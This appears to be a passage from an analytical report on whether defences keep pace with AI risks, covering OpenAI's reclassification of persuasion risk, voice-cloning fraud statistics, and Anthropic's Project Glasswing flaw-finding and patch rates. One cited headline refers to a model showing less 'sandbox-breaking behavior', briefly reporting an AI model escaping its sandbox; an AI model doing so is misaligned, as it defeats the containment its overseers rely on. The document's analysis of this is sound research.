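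None of these reasons was evidence of better defences. The rules and the investigations are safeguards, and they cover only people who use OpenAI's products. The remark about society concerns defences that have yet to be built. OpenAI cited no figures on how many platforms checked the origin of content, or on whether readers had become harder to fool. By contrast, when OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list in the same document, its explanation included real-world obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material and the secrecy of weapon designs. Those are the right kind of reason, though they may not be strong ones.

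OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 framework had set the same sum, or severe harm or death to "many individuals", and OpenAI had included persuasion under that definition. The larger change in 2025 was a set of five criteria, one of which requires harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed.

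### The objections

Several critics argued that OpenAI had underrated the danger. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who had founded an organisation to fight AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their rules just as models were getting close to posing them.

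In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that the criterion persuasion had failed was the one about remedies, on the theory that society can correct a false belief later. He replied that a sufficiently persuasive system could also persuade people not to correct the belief, so the harm might be irreversible even though it was gradual. He accepted that society should deal with medium-level persuasion, but he did not think any response by society could work at the critical level as OpenAI had defined it.

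One AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn. He said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack or a hack, so handling it through terms of service seemed reasonable. A threshold does restrict very little if no test can detect when a model crosses it. But if testing was the obstacle, OpenAI could have put persuasion on its research list, which was for capabilities it could not yet measure rigorously.

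OpenAI took up persuasion again in response to regulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" among its systemic risks. The document sets three tiers of capability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI prefers to watch for misuse after release, so the evidence will depend, as it did in 2019, on what its monitoring can detect.

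### Elections and experiments

Evidence from the 2024 elections gives OpenAI's decision some support. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed *WIRED*'s collection of cases of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

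Both findings suggest that earlier fears of a flood were exaggerated. Both also depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved, so the data include obvious fakes but tend to miss convincing text. Private conversations with a chatbot leave no public post for anyone to check.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

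In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

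These results weaken the argument that persuasion is too vague to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to be exposed to it, measure its effect and compare models, which no one can safely do with a biological weapon. But the results do not show harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition. Participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, whereas a real campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to it, and a shift on a rating scale may not change how someone votes.

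The finding about training also supports one of OpenAI's arguments. If extra training can make a modest model persuasive, thresholds at the leading laboratories would miss much of the danger, and protection would have to come from elsewhere. That is a reason to build defences, but neither experiment tested any. The election studies found little harm from AI in 2024, but did not establish whether this was because platforms stopped it, voters ignored it or few people tried to cause it.

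## Voice cloning and fraud losses

Voice cloning software copies a person's voice from a short recording and then speaks any text in it. Free programs and cheap online services already offer this ability, so developers can't withhold it as OpenAI once withheld GPT-2, and any protection has to come from defences. Fraud is a sensible place to look for the effect of those defences, because criminals can use cloned voices to steal money and several bodies publish yearly totals of fraud losses.

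### What a cloned voice adds

Cloning helps a fraudster most when the victim knows the voice. A parent may hear what sounds like their daughter, crying and asking for bail money, or an accountant may get a call in the chief executive's voice requesting an urgent transfer. Cloning adds less to a call from a fake bank employee, because customers don't know what their bank's staff sound like. Fraudsters can also use a celebrity's cloned voice to advertise a bogus investment, or a customer's cloned voice to get past a bank's voice verification.

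The most useful defences work however convincing the cloned voice is. Someone who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring back on a number they already have. Banks can stop treating a voice as proof of identity, and they can hold a payment while they question the customer. Governments can make banks bear the losses, which gives them a reason to adopt these measures. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the British payments regulator, describes a bank that wrote new rules for flagging suspect payments and added a notice to its app showing whether the bank is really on the phone. The bank reported that these steps helped to achieve a fall of more than 70% in scams where callers posed as its staff.

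UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, calls voice recognition an effective tool in telephone banking, where fraud losses fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. But its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also notes that fewer people now bank by telephone, which would lower losses anyway. The loss figures don't show how much each factor contributed, or how often a cloned voice gets past voice recognition. A bank could measure the success rate of cloned voices by using them to attack its own system, but UK Finance gives no results from such tests.

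### What the loss figures record

The FBI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and UK Finance publish the main data series on fraud losses. The FBI collects complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and the FTC, which handles consumer protection, collects fraud reports from the public and from other organizations.

| Series | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | AI-linked cases |
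|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, internet crime | $20.9 billion | up 26% | 22,364 complaints, $893 million |
| FTC, consumer fraud | $15.9 billion | up 27% | no separate total |
| UK Finance, all payment fraud | £1.28 billion | up 4% | no separate total |
| UK Finance, authorised fraud only | £576 million | up 19% | no separate total |

Payment fraud is authorised when a criminal deceives the customer into making the payment, and unauthorised when the criminal makes it, for example with stolen card details. Scams that use the cloned voice of a customer's daughter or chief executive to trick the customer into paying are authorised fraud.

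The American totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI, so adding them would count some losses twice. Both have risen steeply. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts the growth in reported losses since 2020 at nearly 430%. British losses have grown far less, from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025, though the number of cases reached a record 4.06 million.

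The FBI counted AI-linked cases separately for the first time in 2025. They made up about 4% of reported losses. Distress calls with cloned voices accounted for just over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,000 of all reported losses, according to PPC Land, a news site. The FBI warned that its AI count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The count includes only complaints that refer to AI, and victims fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. This undercounting gets worse as the technology improves. There is also only one year of data, so there is no trend to examine.

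UK Finance has blamed AI for much of the recent rise in British fraud losses. According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance thinks AI makes it easier to mimic friends and relatives and lowers the barrier for criminals. That may be right, but UK Finance's figures can't confirm it, because its members record the type of scam and not the tools used. None of the eight types covers a fake call from a relative.

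Voice cloning should help most with fraud in which criminals pose as a chief executive in a call or message. Losses from this type of fraud fell from £11.9 million in 2024 to £5.6 million in 2025, and cases fell from 277 to 197. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few cases, a single theft of £6 million would have offset nearly the whole fall in losses.

Scams by people posing as police or bank staff fell from 29,406 cases in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and losses fell from £137 million to £56 million. The average loss per case roughly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200. UK Finance attributes the decline in these scams to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. Criminals may also have moved to investment scams, which cost victims 40% more in 2025 than in 2024.

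In UK Finance's data on authorised scams, the share of losses from scams that began by phone or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, while voice cloning became cheaper and better. But the share with no known origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same years, and if most of those scams began with a phone call, the decline disappears.

### How much goes unreported

All these figures leave out victims who tell nobody. The FTC's testimony cites a survey-based study that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC therefore scales up reported losses. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimated that the true cost could be as high as $195.9 billion.

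The upper estimate is about 16 times the reported sum, which amounts to assuming that victims reported roughly 6% of the money they lost. Small changes to that percentage change the estimate a lot. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives reporting rates of 2% to 6.7%, though these are shares of victims, not of money. Applied to money, a rate of 6.7% would multiply the reported sum by about 15, and a rate of 2% would multiply it by 50.

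The reporting rate for very large losses matters most, because the FTC attributes the rise in its total largely to people who lost $100,000 or more. Someone who lost their savings might be more likely to report it than someone who lost $50 on fake shoes, or might be too ashamed to. If people with large losses report more often than average, applying the same underreporting correction to everyone overstates the total.

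FTC (2025) estimated that fraud cost Americans aged 60 and over between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the method. The upper figure is eight times the lower. Reported losses typically change by about a quarter in a year, and at that pace it would take about nine years to get from the bottom of the range to the top. If a defence halved older Americans' true losses, the new total could still be well inside the range.

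Reported losses still grow at the same rate as true losses if the share that victims report stays the same. But nobody measures that share each year. If it rose from 5% to 6.3%, reported losses would go up by 26%, as the FBI's did in 2025, even if actual fraud had not changed. News coverage or an easier complaint form could cause a shift of that size.

A fixed correction does not solve this. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) used US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys and other research to estimate the true cost of scams in 2024 at $119 billion or more. In an update, the Federation multiplied the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. These estimates are useful for judging scale, and they differ substantially from the FTC's. But a series that uses the same multiplier every year rises and falls exactly as the reported figures do.

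### The British repayment rule

Britain offers a better test, because one of its defences has a start date. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise careless. The rule covers transfers between British accounts at different firms, but not payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019, but receiving banks paid nothing under it.

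The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, hired Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier obtained data from 19 firms that handle 95% of the relevant transfers. It compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, and treated the nine months between as a preparation period. After adjusting for a summer peak in scams, it found that losses had fallen by 21%, or £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year). For every £1 million transferred, the amount lost to scams fell from £181 to £116. Different assumptions about the preparation period and the seasons gave monthly falls of between £5.5 million and about £7.7 million.

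UK Finance's figures for the same kind of transfer rose 20% in 2025. Frontier's figures fell, mainly because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the case, and Frontier recorded it when the money moved. Victims of investment scams often take 18 months or more to come forward, so much of the fraud UK Finance counted in 2025 happened before the rule. When Frontier sorted its own data by claim date, it also found a 20% rise between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025.

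Reporting lag probably doesn't explain the whole gap. UK Finance's claims were still 21% higher in late 2025 than in late 2023 even after Frontier excluded investment scams, the slowest type to surface. Some of that growth was real, since the number of scam payments began rising again in April 2025 and passed its 2023 peak by June, mostly because of small purchases of goods that never arrived.

To compare periods fairly, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. But the banks supplied their data in December 2025, when scams from that September were about three months old. Unless Frontier corrected for this, its figures understate losses in the last few months. The effect is probably modest, because even if July to September were missing a fifth of their losses, the fall would shrink from 21% to roughly 16%.

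There are other explanations for the drop:

- Losses may have been falling already. Authorised fraud went down from £583 million in 2021 to £460 million in 2023, before the regulator had settled the final details of the rule. Frontier's "before" period is only nine months long, so it can't measure an earlier trend.
- Other defences arrived at about the same time. A law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule. The regulator had also extended a service that checks the name on an account before a payment goes through, until it covered about 99% of these transfers.
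- The rule gave banks a reason to classify a complaint as a dispute over bad goods, which they need not refund. For every £100 of confirmed scams, they now reject £16 of claims on this ground, and no figures exist from before the rule. If banks had previously counted all of those claims as scams, which is an extreme assumption, the change in labels alone would produce a fall of about 14%.

The best evidence that the rule itself mattered comes from comparing firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut the amount by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, changes were much smaller and some firms made no cut. Receiving banks had faced no repayment costs before, so a new liability should have the most effect on the firms that received the most scam money. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to improve somewhat in the next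 anyway, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of at least half at all five. Payment firms also told Frontier in interviews that the rule had driven their spending on fraud controls.

The Payment Systems Regulator announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". Its consultants, Frontier Economics, concluded that the rule had driven the fall "at least partially". They wrote that they could not measure its effect while controlling for other influences, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. They also thought that fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because of AI, in which case £73 million is too low. The rule very likely reduced this kind of fraud, but the evidence does not show by how much.

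### Where the fraud may have gone

When one kind of fraud becomes harder, criminals can switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. Several kinds of fraud that the rule did not cover grew over the same period.

| Yearly losses | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised payments abroad by consumers | £21 million | £60 million |
| Authorised payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |
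| Unauthorised fraud | £709 million | £703 million |

Tighter checks on British accounts may have led criminals to collect money in foreign ones instead. If this displacement caused all the growth in payments abroad, it would cancel £39 million of the £73 million reduction. Frontier could not determine how much of the growth it caused. The same checks may also have stopped some payments abroad that would otherwise have gone through.

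Cryptocurrency losses grew by more, but we can't just subtract them too, because many banks had already included them in the data that showed the 21% fall. The timing also fits displacement poorly. These losses were rising before the regulator settled the rule in December 2023, rose faster while banks were preparing for it, and dipped slightly once it took effect. Banks that tightened their controls early might have pushed criminals towards cryptocurrency, but the growing popularity of cryptocurrency would produce a similar pattern.

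Total unauthorised fraud losses show little sign of displacement. Between 2023 and 2025, card losses rose by £44 million and losses from online, mobile and telephone banking fell by £47 million.

Fraud specialists who spoke to Frontier had no doubt that criminals switch, and one compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. Frontier also cites a 2025 paper by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, which studied 1.19 million posts on underground forums and found that discussion of ways around a new anti-fraud technology increased after firms introduced it. This shows that criminals look for alternatives, but not how much money they make from them.

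Criminals can use a tool like voice cloning in many kinds of fraud, so a reduction in one kind is weak evidence that society has adapted to it. Total British payment fraud, which includes most of the categories that losses could have shifted to, was about £111 million higher in 2025 than in 2023. The rule may have kept the total from rising further.

### Counting the attempts

The most informative figure would be the loss per attempt, which does not rise merely because criminals try more often.

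For unauthorised fraud, UK Finance already publishes most of the data this requires, because its members report the value of fraud they prevented as well as the value they lost. In remote banking (online, mobile and telephone), losses fell 27% in 2025. The total that criminals tried to steal (losses plus prevented fraud) fell from £409 million to £345 million, and the share they succeeded in stealing fell from 35% to 30%. So about half of the fall in losses came from criminals attempting less, and about half from banks stopping a larger share. This breakdown is a much better basis for judging a defence than the 27% fall alone.

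UK Finance has no such figure for authorised fraud, where cloned voices matter most. It counts a case only if the customer lost money. Some banks work out a rate for themselves. One large bank told Frontier that in 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment went through. But banks see only the attempts that reach the payment stage, so they miss cases where someone recognises a fake call and hangs up.

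In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud detection company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions grew 62% in 2025. Authorised losses rose 19%. Together, these figures would mean that the loss per attempt fell by about 27%. This is only an illustration, because the figures cover different banks and dates, and BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the share of people reporting a fraud to the FTC who say they lost money. That share rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same, according to the FTC. Scams may have become more effective, or people who spotted a scam in time may have become less likely to report it, since they have the least reason to. GAO recommended that federal agencies agree on a definition of scams and produce a government-wide estimate, but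 the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

Loss per attempt could also fall without anyone becoming better at resisting a good call, because AI makes calls so cheap that criminals can make far more of them, including many poor ones that fool hardly anybody. To avoid this problem, researchers could call a sample of consenting company finance departments each year, using the best cloned voices available, and count how many make the requested transfer. The FBI, the FTC and UK Finance include no such test in their series, so a fall in their totals could not be traced to better defences against cloned voices.

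## AI-found software flaws and the rate of patching

Working defences are easier to count for software flaws than for fraud, where totals record only losses. Maintainers, the people who look after a program, record when they learn of a flaw and when they fix it, and security companies can scan machines to see whether the owner has installed the fix. In 2026 AI models began finding thousands of flaws, and Anthropic tried to get them fixed before attackers had similar models.

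### From discovery to installation

Five things have to happen before a user is safe from a flaw:

1. Discovery: a person or a model finds suspicious code, and somebody confirms that the flaw is real.
2. Report: the finder tells the maintainers privately.
3. Fix: the maintainers write and test a change to the code, or patch.
4. Release: they publish a version of the program that contains the patch.
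5. Installation: the owner of each machine installs that version.

Finding a flaw, confirming it, fixing it and installing the fix are jobs for different people, so each step has its own rate. A model can search code all day, and a bigger computing budget makes the search faster. Confirming a flaw takes a skilled reviewer. Many maintainers of open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are volunteers. Installation depends on thousands of IT departments, which often test updates first. If a model finds 100 flaws a week, reviewers confirm 40 and maintainers fix 10, users gain 10 fixes a week, and doubling the model's speed would only add to the backlog.

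A security flaw can be fixed in a project's main code but remain in a version the project has released. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) explains that Nisimi, a researcher, looks for these "backport gaps". A tally of fixes could count such a flaw as fixed while users of that release still run the vulnerable code.

A published fix protects only the users who have installed it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. People who find flaws therefore hold back the details. By convention they wait 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

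### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. Glasswing was an attempt to use the time in between, much as Toner proposes with her adaptation buffer. (In October Anthropic merged it with another access scheme into three tiers, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.)

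Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It concluded that security work, once limited by the speed of finding flaws, was now limited by the speed of checking, reporting and patching them.

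Outsiders can measure patching only in open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without recording it in Anthropic's public ledger. The table combines the May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) preserved, with those on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
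| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23 a week. The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

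Not all of those 4,460 reports are open flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and warns that some may be false positives. Other reports had arrived too recently for anyone to expect a patch.

### Two counts of the same ledger

The best-known criticism of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, accounts for the rest of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of these, 4,866 were with maintainers and not marked fixed, 193 had not yet been sent out, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Over the eight weeks to 2 November, the ledger grew by 4,613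 entries and the number marked fixed rose by 15.

Anthropic's figure of 629 patches and VulnCheck's 217 come from the same data. Cornelißen compared them and found that the 217 are the patched flaws whose ledger status is "fixed". The gap probably exists because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes. The ledger had also lagged in June, when it showed 27 fixes, as VulnCheck noted, although Anthropic was already citing 88 public advisories. So 629 is the better count of patches, and the 15 new fixes in eight weeks probably understate maintainers' work.

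VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is. Anthropic had reported only about one candidate in seven, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Garrity takes the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Maintainers still had to read many of the duplicates, because Anthropic had already sent them.

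Poireault's magazine asked Anthropic for comment and had no reply by publication. In May, the company had already given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people receiving the reports already had too much to do. In October, it wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

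The first of the reasons given in May no longer fully applies. By 2 November, maintainers had had the 1,596 reports from before 22 May for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, which is very unlikely, only 39% of them would have a patch. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, since 1,129 of the reports were sent unchecked, and Anthropic may since have removed others as duplicates. That leaves the third reason, overloaded maintainers, as the main explanation for the missing patches.

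Organisations that fix their own code patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic says this is largely because open-source projects rely on volunteers and coordinated disclosure is slower. Anthropic also says it has dealt with more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

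### Reports that are wrong or overrated

Unchecked reports take up maintainers' time even when the reports are good. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Those findings were 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The confirmed findings also include real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

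The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. They received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published 34 by early November. Of these, they had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be real but of low severity, and were still assessing nine. Six months earlier, five findings that Anthropic had called confirmed yielded only one low-severity flaw. However, curl is a single, carefully maintained project and may have fewer flaws left to find than most. Anthropic has also found a significant flaw in curl, which the project fixed in October, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026).

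Claude's severity ratings also do little to help maintainers decide which flaws to patch first. Cornelißen repeats a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Companies are responding in two ways. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic instead offers a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. *OSS Scanner* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those projects need help least, but sending unreviewed reports to the others would probably make their queues worse.

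### Installation

Data on patch installation come mostly from companies that scan their customers' machines. Verizon, the telecoms company, combines such data with records of breaches in a yearly report. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it can serve only as a baseline from before Glasswing.

Patching was already poor. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, making this a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon measured patching against the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws because attackers are already using them. Yet more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from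 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

Organisations also had nearly 50% more catalogued flaws to patch, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), so some of the fall from 38% to 26% may reflect a longer list rather than less effort. An organisation that fixes 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next has done slightly more work, but its rate falls from 38% to 26%. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records, similarly describes defenders as working harder and still falling behind.

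The 43-day median probably understates how long patching takes, because about three quarters of the flaws were never fully fixed and the median presumably covers only those that were. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's, the credit rating agency, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

Whether 43 days is quick enough depends on how soon after disclosure attacks begin. Tenable says this time is shrinking, but the Verizon figures it relies on measure patching by defenders, not how soon attacks begin. Even on the generous assumption that every machine eventually gets the patch, at a steady pace that covers half of them in 43 days, 85% would still be open to attack ten days after the patch's release. After 45 days, when the usual waiting period ends and those who found the flaw may publish its details, 48% would still be open to attack.

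Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. It found in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. If it drops the extra wait after a patch, users would have about 16 days to install the fix before the details came out, and at the same pace 77% of machines would still be unpatched. A short deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave a flaw for months, but it doesn't make IT departments install the fix faster.

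### How many flaws attackers use

Most software flaws are never used in a known attack. Public databases give each flaw an identifier called a CVE. According to VulnCheck figures that the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026, the number of new CVEs that year had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month, more than twice the 2025 total, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

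If the number of published flaws doubled in a year from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still used 1.4% of them, the number used would rise from about 700 to about 1,400. Defenders who patch only exploited flaws would then have about twice as much urgent work. The 1.4% share is also provisional, because attackers may start using a flaw months after its publication, and nobody may notice when they do.

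Garrity linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%, which he takes as a reason to doubt that the flaws matter much to attackers. If these flaws were typical, about six would have been attacked, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. Many of the 442 are also recent, so attacks on them may still come. Glasswing was also meant to keep this count low by letting maintainers know about a flaw before the public does. The low count therefore doesn't show whether attackers didn't want these flaws or defenders fixed them in time.

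CVE counts also understate what AI found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, groups bugs it finds internally into shared CVEs, and three of its CVEs from April cover 316 bugs. Garrity's figure of about 0.5% for Anthropic's share of the year's CVEs is accurate, but it is a poor measure of Anthropic's share of the flaws.

### Firefox as a test of a hardened product

Firefox is a good test case for whether a product can run out of flaws. Mozilla has worked on its security for two decades, pays outsiders to look for flaws, and has the staff to fix what they find. Mozilla also started working with Anthropic's models early.

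Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

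In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". Any fixed piece of code must have a finite number of defects, but Mozilla's engineers wrote more cautiously that they had not yet found all the latent bugs.

In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, said that each round of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but that the new model had roughly doubled Mozilla's discovery figures compared with Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes him without saying which figures he meant. The two campaigns may also have covered different code or had different budgets, so the doubling is a rough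 guide. But if few bugs had remained, the new model's results should have gone down.

When Mythos 5.1 stops finding bugs in Firefox, Mozilla learns that the model has found about all it can with those instructions and that much computing time, but not how many bugs are left. A claim that Firefox is secure against Mythos 5.1 could be true without showing that Firefox is secure against an attacker using Mythos 5.2. The claim would also go out of date as Mozilla added new code.

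A claim that software withstood the best current model can still be useful. Open models trail the leading ones at hacking by some months, so the software has some protection against attackers who will get an equivalent model for free next year. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which model was used, how much effort was spent, which version of the software was tested and what counted as a failure.

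Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out of it and take over the computer. Mozilla generally doesn't check whether a given bug would work in a real attack. It assumes that the bug might, and fixes it. The 180 high-severity bugs were therefore not 180 ways to take over a computer, and a count of bugs is a poor measure of how hard Firefox is to attack.

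Mozilla's best evidence that a defence worked came from the model's failed attacks. Outside researchers had earlier escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its main process. Mozilla responded by freezing those objects by default, which blocked the whole technique. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, all stopped by the change. Because this defence doesn't depend on finding every bug, it should hold up better against the next model.

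### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, also works for software flaws. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one search of a program finds 60 flaws and a second, separate search finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the 60 flaws known from the first. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 50 flaws are half of the total, so there are about 100:

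**total ≈ first search × second search ÷ overlap = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100**

Together the searches found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 unfound. Luck also affects the overlap, and with numbers this small the true total could easily be between 85 and 115, leaving 5 to 35 flaws unfound.

The larger problem is that the formula is accurate only if the searches are independent. Suppose the program contains 150 flaws. Two unrelated searches that found 60 and 50 of them would share about 20, and the formula would give the right total. But two models that learned from similar code tend to find the same kinds of mistake, so they might share 30. The formula would then give 100 again, implying that 20 flaws remain when the real number is 70. If the program also had 300 flaws of a kind that neither model can recognise, the estimate would still be 100, because those flaws would not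 appear in either count or in the overlap.

Searches can also overlap too little. Mozilla directs its models to particular files, and if a second search skipped the files the first had covered, the overlap would be close to zero and the estimate far too high. Both searches need to cover the same version of the same code. Successive Firefox campaigns can't be compared this way, because Mozilla had fixed the earlier bugs by the time the later model started.

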